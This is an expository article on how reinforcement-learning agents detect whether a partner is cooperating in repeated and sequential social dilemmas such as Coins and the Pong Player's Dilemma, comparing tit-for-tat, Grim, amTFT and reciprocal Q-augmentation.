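# How an agent can tell whether its partner is cooperating in games that unfold over time

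## Why is it hard to tell whether a partner is cooperating?

Conditional cooperation means cooperating only with those who cooperate. Biologists and game theorists have studied it for decades. Researchers who train artificial agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error, guided by rewards) now study it too, mostly in two-player games where both players do well if both cooperate but each could do better by cheating. A conditional cooperator has to decide whether the other player, its *partner*, is cooperating before it can choose its own behaviour. This is easy in the simplest games, where every move is labelled as cooperating or cheating. It is harder in games that unfold over hundreds of small moves, because the moves have no such labels and the agent has to infer whether its partner is cooperating.

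### Games with labelled moves

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the version political scientist Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments around 1980, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but two defectors each earn less than two cooperators. Players can avoid this outcome when the game is repeated, because they can base each move on the partner's earlier ones. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted to the tournaments, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

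Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs. Its short program receives the partner's last move as a number, 0 for cooperate and 1 for defect, and returns the same number. The program doesn't have to judge whether the partner cooperated, because the rules of the game have already classified the move.

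Even when each move is labelled as cooperation or defection, an agent can't be sure why its partner made it. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, so that a player sometimes defected while meaning to cooperate (an *action error*), the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection provokes a retaliation, which provokes another. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) discusses two changes that help reciprocal strategies handle this uncertainty: generosity (letting some defections pass) and contrition (accepting the retaliation that one's own error provoked).

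### Cooperation spread over many moves

Most situations outside the laboratory have no actions labelled "cooperate" or "defect". Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperativeness is a property of whole policies, not of elementary actions such as a step to the left. They added that it usually comes in degrees, and that players often see only part of what the others are doing. Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, built small grid games in which players can only step to a neighbouring square or wait, and observed that there is no single moment when cooperation "happens".

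Such a game is formally called a *Markov game*. At each step the game is in some state $s$ (for example, the positions of everything on a board), and both players act at once. The state and the two actions determine each player's reward, $r_i(s,a_1,a_2)$, and the probabilities of the next state, $\tau(s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)$. A *policy* $\pi_i(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that player $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. For a given pair of policies, player $i$'s *value* in state $s$, $V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_{i,t}\right]$, is the total reward the player can expect from there on, where a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

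The *Q-value* $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future reward that player $i$ expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and both players follow the stated policies afterwards. The *advantage*, $A_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-V_i(s)$, is how much the action raises or lowers that expected total compared with following the policy.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, define cooperative policies as a pair $(\pi_1^C,\pi_2^C)$ that maximises the players' combined payoff, $V_1+V_2$. When player 1 compares its partner's actions with $\pi_2^C$, that policy is player 1's *cooperative reference policy*. The game is a *social dilemma* if a player can gain by leaving the cooperative policy while the other keeps to it, so that $V_2(\pi_1^C,\pi_2')>V_2(\pi_1^C,\pi_2^C)$ for some $\pi_2'$. Leibo and colleagues use a slightly wider definition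 that includes games like the stag hunt, where defecting on a cooperator earns 3 and cooperating with one earns 4. Nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator in such a game, but a player who fears that the other will defect may still defect first.

These definitions give limited help in telling who is cooperating. Leibo and colleagues define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one for cooperation and one for defection, and *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses the same construction. Someone has to decide which policies belong in each set before applying the definition. Leibo and colleagues decide by choosing a behaviour to measure and two cut-offs. In Gathering, a game in which players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam, they counted how often a policy fired the beam. This measure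 is reasonable there because firing earns nothing in itself, but each new game needs its own measure, and a policy that falls between the two cut-offs belongs to neither set.

Defining cooperation as maximising the sum of rewards carries over from game to game much better, but it ignores how the rewards are shared. In one of the grid games of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, each player has a goal worth 10 points, every move costs a point, and one player must walk around the other. The player who makes the detour gets 7 points and the other gets 9. The total is 16 whoever makes the detour, so a partner who never gives way is cooperating perfectly by this definition. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid this problem by assuming that all cooperative policies split the total in the same way and that players can mix them freely. They defend the sum as natural for the symmetric games they study, and note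 that people also care about how a total is shared.

### Coins and the Pong Player's Dilemma

Both test games are symmetric in this sense. In Coins, a red player and a blue player move around a 5×5 board, one square at a time. Coins appear one at a time, each on a random square and randomly red or blue. A player earns 1 point for moving onto any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A coin therefore adds 1 to the joint total if the player of its colour takes it and subtracts 1 if the other player does, so the cooperative policy is to collect only one's own colour.

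Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some agents on their own reward alone and others on the sum of both players' rewards, and then paired them. Two cooperative agents averaged 68 points each. Two selfish agents, who took every coin they could reach, averaged 2. A selfish agent paired with a cooperative one made 109 and left its partner with −56. (Scores from other papers may not be comparable. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the 5×5 board, but *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) uses the other common version, a 3×3 board with wrap-around edges and a coin of each colour in play.)

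The Pong Player's Dilemma is a version of the Atari game Pong in which a player earns 1 for scoring and the other player loses 2. The two players do best together if neither scores, and the cooperative agents learned to hit the ball gently back and forth. Two cooperative agents still averaged −1 each, which works out to about one goal each per game (1 − 2 = −1). Conceding a goal is therefore weak evidence that the partner is trying to score. Two selfish agents averaged −7 each, and when a selfish agent played a cooperative one, the selfish agent earned 13 and the cooperative one lost 26.

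### One step, four explanations

Suppose Red is a conditional cooperator playing Coins with Blue. A red coin lies in the top row, on the third square from the left, and Blue stands in the top left corner. Under Red's reference policy, Blue would move down. Blue instead moves right, to the square next to the red coin.

The step may be *a different but equally good route*. With no blue coin on the board, a cooperative Blue can do no better than move towards the middle and wait. By symmetry, the square to the right of the corner and the square below it are the same average distance, 3.4 steps, from the next coin. The step may also be *clumsiness*: Blue meant to go down and made the wrong move, or its policy is a neural network that still makes slightly poor choices in corners after training. It may be *retaliation*, if Red took a blue coin twenty steps ago and Blue is on its way to take a red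 one in return. Or it may be *theft*, if Blue is approaching the coin because it takes any coin it can reach.

Now suppose Blue takes one more step, onto the red coin. This rules out the harmless route, since no policy that maximises the joint total makes this move. Clumsiness is still possible, and a single accident would explain it, because the step before may have been innocent. Retaliation and theft would look identical at that moment, since in both cases Blue takes the coin, gaining 1 while Red loses 2. Telling them apart requires knowing whether Red had taken a blue coin before, and whether Blue keeps taking red ones after Red has left Blue's coins alone for a while.

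How Red should respond depends on which explanation is right. A detour calls for no response, and a slip for little or none. Withdrawing cooperation makes sense if the partner is a thief, but if the partner is retaliating, it prolongs a feud that Red started. Because the same behaviour can fit several intentions, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model assigns probabilities to the partner's possible intentions and updates them using Bayes' rule.

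### Why the agent needs a memory

A policy of the kind defined above depends only on the current state, which makes conditional cooperation impossible in Coins. Once Blue has taken the coin, the board shows two players and no coin, as it might if Red had collected it, so Red cannot tell from the board whether Blue cooperated. Lerer and Peysakhovich conclude that an agent that acts only on the current state cannot maintain cooperation in either of their games. Such a policy also gives Blue no incentive to cooperate, because if Red's later behaviour cannot depend on what Blue does now, Blue loses nothing by taking the coin.

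In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy with no memory can sustain only mutual defection, but one bit of memory, enough to store the partner's last move, can sustain cooperation (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). Whether it does depends on how much the players value future rewards, which is set by the discount factor $\gamma$. Against tit-for-tat, with Axelrod's payoffs, a partner who always cooperates earns $3/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted points. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns $5/(1-\gamma^2)$, which is more whenever $\gamma$ is below 2/3.

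An agent that remembers its partner's past moves can cooperate conditionally, but it may not learn to. Lerer and Peysakhovich gave learning agents a record of the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is all that tit-for-tat needs, and trained them against each other. The agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice in every round, so that the game was no longer a dilemma. For Coins and Pong, Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore designed by hand the summary of the past that their agent keeps.

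### The four parts of a classifier

Any procedure for classifying a partner needs a *reference* (what would a cooperator have done?), a *measure of departure* from it, a *rule for adding up* departures over time, and a *threshold* beyond which the agent stops treating the partner as a cooperator. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, where every move is clearly labelled as cooperation or defection, the designer must still choose how to add up defections and where to set the threshold. Danny Champion's program, which came second in Axelrod's second tournament, cooperates for ten rounds and then plays tit-for-tat for fifteen. After that, it defects only if the partner has just defected, has cooperated in under 60% of rounds so far, and has a cooperation rate below a random number drawn between 0 and 100%.

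*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for Markov games that sees only its own rewards and switches between a cooperative and a defecting policy. The agent scores each step with Q-values and keeps a running total that cannot fall below zero. Without this floor, a partner could build up credit through a long spell of good behaviour and use it to offset a run of thefts.

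| Classifier | Reference | Departure | Adding up | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defection | Last round only | One defection |
| Champion's program, from round 26 | Cooperate | Defection | Cooperation rate since the start | Rate under 60%, plus a fresh defection and a random draw |
| Beam count in Gathering | Leave the beam alone | Each shot | Shots per unit of time with both players in the game | Two cut-offs with a gap between them |
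| Reciprocal Q-augmentation | The agent's own cooperative policy | Difference in Q-values | Running total with a floor at zero | A set level of the total |

A threshold can produce a *false alarm*, which classes a cooperator as a defector, or a *missed defection*, which classes a defector as a cooperator. In a companion paper, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) give three reasons why an agent's results with a cooperator will differ from what it expects over a game of finite length: the partner learned a slightly different cooperative policy, the starting position affected the results, or the rewards involved luck. A threshold has to allow for all of these differences, so a careful defector can go undetected by keeping the agent's results within the allowed range. A stricter threshold catches more defectors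 but also misclassifies more cooperators.

Some false alarms, however, come from how the agent measures departures from cooperation, and adjusting the threshold does little to prevent them. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested a strategy called Grim, which compares each of the partner's actions with the one its own cooperative policy prescribes and plays selfishly for the rest of the game after the first mismatch. In Coins, two Grim agents earned 2 points each, the same as two agents that always played selfishly. When paired with a fully cooperative agent, Grim scored 109 points and its partner scored −56, the same result as when an always-selfish agent took Grim's place. Grim had treated harmless differences in its partner's actions as defections.

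A version of Grim that tolerated more mismatches would probably have reached the same verdict later. Harmless mismatches can occur at almost any step, but thefts can occur only when a coin of the wrong colour is within reach, so a count of mismatches mostly reflects the partner's movement habits. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the remedy Lerer and Peysakhovich propose, measures departure by how much the partner gained from its action. By that measure, Blue's step to the right adds nothing until Blue takes the coin.

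## Can defection be measured by what the partner gains?

Some departures from a cooperative reference policy don't benefit the partner, so they are poor evidence that it is cheating. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) around this observation. After each step, an amTFT agent estimates how much more reward its partner can now expect than if the partner had acted as a cooperator would. The agent keeps a running total of these gains and stops cooperating for a while once the total passes a threshold. Gain is a natural measure of defection in a social dilemma, because the dilemma exists only if a player can benefit by leaving the cooperative policy.

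### Learning what cooperators and defectors do

Before it meets a partner, the agent has to learn what cooperation and defection look like in the game. It does this by *self-play*, or playing against copies of itself. In one training run, both copies receive the sum of the two players' rewards at every step, so they learn the cooperative policies $\pi_1^C$ and $\pi_2^C$. In the other, each copy receives only its own reward, so they learn the selfish policies $\pi_1^D$ and $\pi_2^D$. In Coins, the cooperative players learn to leave each other's coins alone, and the selfish players learn to take every coin.

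The agent needs both policies in each pair. If it plays Red, it acts with Red's policies and uses Blue's to work out what a cooperative or selfish Blue would do. Training is ordinary self-play, apart from the summed reward in the first run. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore expect the method to work wherever self-play already produces strong players of purely competitive games.

### The debit

Suppose the agent is player 1 and is currently cooperating. In state $s$ its partner takes action $a_2$, while the reference policy prescribes $a_2^C$. The *debit* for that step is

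$$D(s,a_2)=Q_2^{CC}(s,a_2)-Q_2^{CC}(s,a_2^C),$$

where $Q_2^{CC}$ is the partner's Q-value if both players follow the cooperative policies from the next step onwards. Both terms count the partner's rewards only. If the reference policy picks at random among several actions, the second term is an average over them, and the debit is then the advantage of the partner's action.

The agent adds each debit to a running total $W$. When $W$ exceeds a threshold $T$, the agent plays its selfish policy for enough steps that the partner loses more than it had gained. It then resets $W$ to zero and cooperates again.

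In Coins, a Blue player that steps onto a red coin immediately earns 1 point, while a cooperative step would have earned nothing. Both futures being compared are cooperative from then on, so they are worth nearly the same to Blue, and the debit is about 1. It is slightly more if Red was far from the coin, because the next coin then appears sooner than it otherwise would have. Red loses 2 points in the theft, but this loss is not part of the calculation. Some later methods do use the agent's own loss when the partner's rewards are hidden.

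A detour that leaves Blue equally well placed has a debit of 0. So does a step towards a red coin, even if Blue means to steal it, because the calculation assumes that Blue will cooperate from the next step and leave the coin alone. If each theft counts as exactly 1 and the threshold is 3, Red stops cooperating after the fourth:

| Blue's action | Debit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a red coin | 1 | 1 |
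| Takes an unexpected but equally good route | 0 | 1 |
| Takes a second red coin | 1 | 2 |
| Takes a third red coin | 1 | 3 |
| Takes a fourth red coin | 1 | 4, above the threshold |

There is a simple way to interpret the running total. A Q-value is the reward at this step plus the discounted value of the state that follows, so while the agent is cooperating, the debit at step $t$ equals

$$D_t=r_{2,t}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_2^{CC}(s_{t+1})\right]-V_2^{CC}(s_t).$$

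When we discount these debits and add them up, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel except for the effects of chance. This leaves the reward the partner has collected, plus what it can still expect from the current state, minus what it could have expected at the start if both players had cooperated throughout. The total is therefore an estimate of how far ahead the partner is compared with cooperating. (The agent's own total is not discounted, but this makes little difference over a short game if $\gamma$ is close to 1.)

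Good luck doesn't add to a partner's total debit, because each debit uses the expected value of the next state, not the value of the state that actually came up. If three blue coins in a row happen to appear next to Blue, Blue's rewards go up but its total debit doesn't. Peysakhovich and Lerer's later agent lacks this protection because it judges its partner only by the rewards the agent itself receives.

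### Estimating the debit by simulation

To compute a debit, the agent needs Q-values for its partner. Lerer and Peysakhovich found it hard to train a neural network to predict these values, for two reasons.

The first is that the agent adds up its estimates over a whole game. An estimate that is 0.05 points too high is accurate enough for most purposes, but if the same error occurs at every step, it adds 5 points to the total after 100 steps. A perfect cooperator would then look worse than a partner who had stolen four coins. Random errors are less harmful because some are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel.

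The second reason is that two cooperative policies playing each other rarely reach states in which one player has just taken the other's coin. The network is therefore trained on few examples of what happens after that, and its estimates are least reliable for the actions that the agent needs to detect.

Lerer and Peysakhovich used *rollouts* (simulated continuations of the game) instead. The procedure has four steps:

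1. The agent copies the current state into a simulator.
2. It lets the simulated partner take the action the real partner took, has both players follow the cooperative policies for a number of further steps, and adds up the partner's rewards.
3. It returns to the same state and does this again with the action that the reference policy prescribes.
4. It repeats both simulations many times, averages the partner's total reward for each action, and takes the difference.

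A rollout can start from any state, including one that cooperative training never reached, and it computes rewards from the game's real rules instead of estimating them with a network. However, the agent needs a simulator that it can set to any state, knowledge of the partner's reward function, and enough computing time to simulate many games after every real step. The cooperative policies also have to behave sensibly in the simulated states, since a policy that gets stuck after a theft would distort the comparison.

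Rollouts also have random error, which gets worse with length. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, reimplemented amTFT and found that long rollouts made the debit so variable that the agent detected defections that had not happened. For example, if the partner's reward over one rollout has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the agent runs 100 independent rollouts for each of the two actions, the estimated debit has a standard error of about 0.28. After 100 steps, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of about 2.8, which is nearly as large as a threshold of 3.

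Stastny and colleagues dropped the rollouts and calculated the debit from immediate rewards alone, as what the partner received for its action minus what it would have received for the cooperative one. This works for thefts in Coins, because the thief gets its point at once. It would work badly in the Pong Player's Dilemma, where a hard shot earns nothing until the ball passes the other player many steps later. By then, the partner's action no longer affects whether the goal counts. The difference in immediate reward is zero both when the partner hits the shot and when it scores, so it could score repeatedly without adding to its total debit.

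### Actions that cost the partner reward

The debit is negative when the partner does worse for itself than a cooperator would. Suppose Blue wanders about while a blue coin lies next to it. If Blue loses a tenth of a point for each step of delay, ten wasted steps take 1 point off its running total of debits, which is enough to cancel a theft. Blue gets this credit even though the delay also hurts Red, who has to wait for the next coin because coins appear one at a time.

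A selfish partner would have no reason to use this loophole, because the total measures how far ahead the partner is, and a Blue player that wastes 1 point and then steals 1 point has gained nothing. The agent is less well protected, since Red has lost 2 points to the theft and some more to the delay, yet its total for Blue is back at zero. A partner that steals clumsily, or is willing to lose points to do harm, can therefore do a lot of damage before an amTFT agent responds. A floor at zero, like the one Morri and colleagues use, would erase credit earned before the first theft but not after it.

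Ignoring all negative debits would make false alarms much more common. Even when a partner cooperates perfectly, the estimated debits scatter around zero, and the negative errors offset the positive ones. Without the negative errors, the positive ones would accumulate. With the standard error of 0.28 from the example above (and normally distributed errors), the total would rise by about 0.11 per step and pass 3 in under 30 steps.

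Comparing only immediate rewards makes credit much easier to earn. If Blue is next to a blue coin and steps away from it, the cooperative action would have earned 1 and Blue's action earned 0, so the debit is −1. But Blue hasn't lost a point, because it can still come back for the coin. By stepping away several times, it could build up enough credit for several thefts while delaying its reward by only a few steps. With a rollout, the debit would reflect only the delay.

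Negative debits also explain a failure that Stastny and colleagues observed in a repeated game with no temptation to cheat. Two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player earns 4 and the second earns 1. If both choose S, they earn 2 each, and if their choices differ, they earn nothing. An agent that maximises the sum of rewards chooses B, for a total of 5, while one that tries to raise the lower of the two rewards chooses S. When player 1 is the first kind of agent and player 2 is the second, both earn nothing in every round.

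Neither amTFT agent treats this as defection. Player 1 calculates that player 2 earned 0 by choosing S and would have earned 1 by choosing B, a debit of −1. Player 2 calculates a debit of −2 for player 1. Each agent's total for the other keeps falling, so neither ever changes its behaviour. Stastny and colleagues don't think the agents should punish each other here, since neither is cheating, but they point out that amTFT has no other way to respond.

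### When punishment deters a selfish partner

Lerer and Peysakhovich's main theoretical result is that, under certain conditions, a partner who cares only about its own reward does best by cooperating with an amTFT agent. The agent measures the partner's gain rather than its own loss because a punishment deters a selfish partner only if it takes away more reward than the partner gained by defecting.

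Suppose the partner gains $D$ by defecting, the game moves to state $s'$, and the agent then plays selfishly for $k$ steps before it returns to cooperation. Defecting once doesn't pay if

$$\gamma\left[V_2^{CC}(s')-V_2^{(k)}(s')\right]>D,$$

where $V_2^{(k)}(s')$ is the partner's value if both players are selfish for $k$ steps and cooperate afterwards. The theorem requires mutual cooperation to be worth enough more to the partner than mutual selfishness for some punishment to achieve this. It also requires that the partner can do no better during the punishment than to play selfishly itself, or it might find a way to escape the loss.

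Axelrod's version of the prisoner's dilemma illustrates the condition. A partner that defects while the agent cooperates earns 5 instead of 3, so the debit is 2. In each round of mutual defection that follows, the partner earns 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. One round of punishment isn't enough, because the loss comes a round later and is discounted to $2\gamma$. Two rounds are enough if $\gamma+\gamma^2>1$, which holds when $\gamma$ is above about 0.62. If $\gamma$ is one half or less, even permanent punishment can't outweigh the gain, and the partner will defect however accurately the agent measures defection.

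A harsher punishment makes the condition easier to meet. Stastny and colleagues had their agent play a policy that minimises the partner's reward, and Morri and colleagues train an adversarial policy for the same purpose. The original amTFT agent punishes by playing selfishly, which lowers the partner's reward less but lets the agent keep pursuing its own.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has correct policies and Q-values for both players, which means full access to the partner's rewards. With exact values, the agent could respond to any positive debit, but a real agent needs a margin of error, so the partner can gain up to $T$ points without consequences. This limit applies to the partner's total gain since the last punishment. With $T=3$, Blue can steal three coins, but it can't keep stealing one coin in twenty for the rest of a long game unless it also gives up reward elsewhere.

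Using the debit also requires assuming that all cooperative policies split the total in the same way (Lerer and Peysakhovich call such policies *exchangeable*), because any gain for the partner counts as a departure from cooperation. In the grid game where one player must walk around the other, suppose the agent's reference policy has the partner make the detour and score 7 points. If the agent steps aside instead and the partner goes straight, the partner scores 9 and its debit is 2, although the total hasn't changed.

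### How the method performed in Coins

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in a tournament, with 1,000 games for each pairing of strategies. The other strategies were pure cooperation, pure selfishness and Grim, which stops cooperating for good at the first mismatched action. The average scores in Coins when each strategy played against itself were:

| Strategy | Points per player |
|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 68 |
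| amTFT | 63 |
| Grim | 2 |
| Pure selfishness | 2 |

The amTFT agents thus earned about 93% as much as pure cooperators. An amTFT agent plays the same policy as a pure cooperator until it detects a defection, so apart from chance differences between games, the 5 points each agent lost must come from false alarms and the punishments that followed. Each coin taken by the wrong player lowers the joint total by 2 points compared with the right player taking it, so about five thefts per game, out of roughly 136 coins, would produce the two players' combined loss of 10 points.

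Grim raises false alarms far more readily. If a well-trained cooperator's action differs from the prescribed one at 5% of steps, it has only a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 steps without a mismatch. At a 1% mismatch rate, the chance is still only 37%.

Better training wouldn't solve this problem, because often there is no single correct action to learn. A player waiting in the middle of the board for the next coin may have several equally good moves, and two cooperative policies need not choose the same one. Training also corrects a policy least where its choice of action has little effect on its reward, so mismatches should be most common where they matter least. A rule that counts mismatches weights them all equally, whereas the debit gives little or no weight to those with little or no effect on the partner's reward.

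However, some of the gap between 63 and 2 also arises because the amTFT agent tolerates small gains and returns to cooperation after punishing, while Grim does neither. An action-matching rule with a limited punishment would presumably score more than 2, although it would keep punishing cooperators.

The method's results in the Pong Player's Dilemma are harder to use because the paper's summary figures don't match the table in its appendix. Coins is also the game in which amTFT should do best, because each theft happens in a single step, the thief benefits immediately, and the rules are simple enough to simulate with little computation.

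In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) treated the Coins result as a standard to match. They trained agents to imitate how well or badly their partner behaved, without giving them separate cooperative and selfish policies in advance. These agents earned more in Coins than selfish ones did, but fell short of what the paper calls amTFT's "near-perfect cooperation". Eccles and colleagues had rebuilt the game, so they didn't compare scores directly. They concluded that when an agent can learn pure cooperation and pure defection beforehand and simulate both, it is worth doing so.

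They also listed reasons to look for an alternative to amTFT. An amTFT agent has only two ways to behave, and in many games it isn't clear what pure cooperation or pure defection would be. The method handles only two players, and it relies on planning with policies learned in advance, which is less flexible than learning during play.

### A partner that learns

The partners in the tournament had fixed strategies, so it couldn't show whether amTFT makes cooperation worthwhile for a partner that can change its strategy. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this by fixing one player's strategy and training the other by ordinary reinforcement learning on its own reward. The learner came to exploit a fixed player that always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with one that used amTFT, and both players then did better than two selfish agents would have.

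This agrees with the theorem, but it requires less of the partner. The theorem concerns a partner that works out its best response to the agent's strategy. The learner only has to learn, over many games, that taking the other player's coins tends to be followed by a period of low rewards, and it can do this without understanding debits or thresholds.

But a partner that meets an amTFT agent only once has no time to learn from the punishment, and may not even realise it is being punished. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted the agent's behaviour to be easy to understand, which would help, but a person or program that sees the agent suddenly start taking its coins might well conclude that the agent was selfish all along.

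### Partners with a different idea of cooperation

An amTFT agent compares its partner's behaviour with one cooperative policy, which it learned by maximising the sum of rewards. A partner may also be trying to cooperate but have a different goal, such as a more equal division of rewards. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, and they built a version of Coins to test how amTFT responds to it.

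In their game, two coins appear at the same time. The players can collect the first only by stepping onto it together, and only the player of the matching colour can collect the second. The players' total reward is highest if they always collect the shared coin, but one player then gets more than the other. If the players also care about equality, the one who gets less should be allowed to take its private coin occasionally.

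When an agent maximises the sum and its disadvantaged partner cares about equality, the partner gains something the agent's reference policy would have denied it each time it takes its private coin. The debit is therefore positive, and the agent eventually punishes the partner. Stastny and colleagues observed this kind of mistake in their experiments, where the agent classed some of its partner's actions as defection although the partner was following its own impartial standard.

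Each pair's score runs from 0, where cooperation failed completely, to 1, where the result was the best possible by at least one of the two standards. Pairs scored 0.82 when both players maximised the sum and 0.95 when both cared about equality. When the players had different standards, the score was 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which standard. This is probably because the standards conflict only when the disadvantaged player wants equality. If that player maximises the sum instead, it never takes a coin that its partner would object to.

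Stastny and colleagues then gave the agent both standards. Before punishing, the modified agent checks whether its partner's behaviour fits the other standard, and if so, it picks again at random which standard to follow. Two agents of this kind scored 0.91. But a stubborn partner can exploit this flexibility, because the agent will end up following whichever standard the partner insists on. Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, and that an agent becomes easier to exploit as it can get along with more kinds of cooperator.

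Even this version of amTFT has to know the partner's rewards, in training to maximise measures that include them and during play to calculate each debit. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, partly because people who deploy such systems may have reasons to misrepresent their preferences. If Blue could convince Red that red coins were worth nothing to Blue, Red would calculate a debit of about zero for every theft.

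## What if the partner's rewards cannot be seen?

An agent can't calculate a debit without knowing how much reward its partner gets from each action. But it knows its own rewards, and in most social dilemmas a partner that cheats makes the agent worse off. Several methods therefore measure how much reward the agent loses because of its partner's behaviour. In Coins, such a method counts the 2 points Red loses to a theft but not the 1 point Blue gains.

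Judging the partner by the agent's own reward needs less information than the debit, but an agent can lose reward for reasons other than cheating, such as a partner's clumsiness or bad luck. The methods differ mainly in what they compare the agent's reward with and in whether they judge each action separately or only the total.

### Learning to cooperate from one's own rewards

An agent that uses reciprocal Q-augmentation (RQA), the method of Morri and colleagues, first needs a cooperative policy. It can't learn one by maximising the sum of both players' rewards, because it observes only its own. So it estimates its partner's reward as the reward it would get itself if the two players swapped places.

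The agent has to predict the partner's move. Morri and colleagues train three neural networks together to do this. The first summarises the states and actions so far. The second turns that summary into a short list of numbers $z$ that describes the partner's current behaviour. The third takes $z$, the state and an action the agent is considering, and predicts how the partner will respond. The training penalises sudden changes in $z$.

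If the agent is player 1 and $\hat a_2$ is the predicted response to its action $a_1$, the cooperative policy maximises

$$Q_1^C(s,a_1,a_2)=Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)+\alpha\,Q_1(s,\hat a_2,a_1),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much weight the partner gets. In the last term the actions have changed places, so it gives the value to the agent of making the partner's move while the partner makes the agent's. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that Morri and colleagues use, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If the agent cooperates and expects the partner to defect, the swapped term for that round is 4, which is what the partner would really get.

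The agent learns a defecting policy in the same way, except that it subtracts the swapped term. Both policies rely on the players having the same actions and similar incentives, though the payoffs needn't be equal. Morri and colleagues gave the two players different payoffs in three simple games, and pairs of RQA agents still reached the best joint result in all of them.

### How the agent detects defection

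The agent keeps a running total $G$ and updates it after each step:

$$G_t=\max(0,\;G_{t-1}+\delta_t),$$

$$\delta_t=\sum_{a}\pi_1^C(a\mid s_t)\,Q_1^C(s_t,a_1,a)-Q_1^C(s_t,a_1,a_2).$$

The sum is the value the agent would expect if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy, $\pi_1^C$. The last term is the value given what the partner actually did. When $G$ passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for $K$ steps, then resets $G$ to zero and cooperates again.

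Because the formula contains $Q_1^C$, it appears to take the partner's welfare into account, but the swapped term cancels. That term depends on the agent's action and the partner's *predicted* response, and has the same value whatever the partner actually did. Call it $P$. The probabilities in $\pi_1^C$ add up to 1, so (if the agent uses the same $z$ throughout)

$$\delta_t=\sum_a\pi_1^C(a\mid s_t)\left[Q_1(s_t,a_1,a)+\alpha P\right]-\left[Q_1(s_t,a_1,a_2)+\alpha P\right]$$

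$$=\sum_a\pi_1^C(a\mid s_t)\,Q_1(s_t,a_1,a)-Q_1(s_t,a_1,a_2).$$

When the partner's rewards cannot be seen, the agent can still score the partner's action using the agent's own loss. The agent's estimate of the partner's welfare affects which policy it uses as its reference, but is not used directly to score the action.

Suppose the agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and its cooperative policy cooperates 95% of the time. Looking only at the current round, the agent expects 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points. If the partner defects, the agent gets nothing and $\delta$ is 2.85. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 points and $\delta$ is −0.15. The debit for the same defection would be 1, because the partner gets 4 points instead of the 3 it would have got by cooperating.

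An agent can easily use its own policy as the reference in a game where both players have the same two choices. On a board, it first has to look at the position from the partner's side. Otherwise Red, whose own policy is to collect red coins, would expect a cooperative Blue to collect red coins too.

### Results against a learning partner

Morri and colleagues paired RQA agents with agents trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise their own reward. They chose PPO because two PPO agents playing each other did worst in their earlier tests. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10 and does best by naming slightly less than the other. In one version the RQA agent had learned its policies beforehand, and in the other it learned them while playing. The two players' combined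 rewards at the end of training were:

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO and pre-trained RQA | PPO and learning RQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The RQA agent needed to be able to switch policies. When it always used its cooperative policy, it earned 0.7 per round of the prisoner's dilemma, while its PPO partner earned 3.7.

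These results show that an agent can teach a selfish learner to cooperate without seeing the learner's rewards. They are less informative about detecting defection in games where it is hard to recognise, because each choice in the prisoner's dilemma is either cooperation or defection, and the agent immediately loses 3 points when its partner defects.

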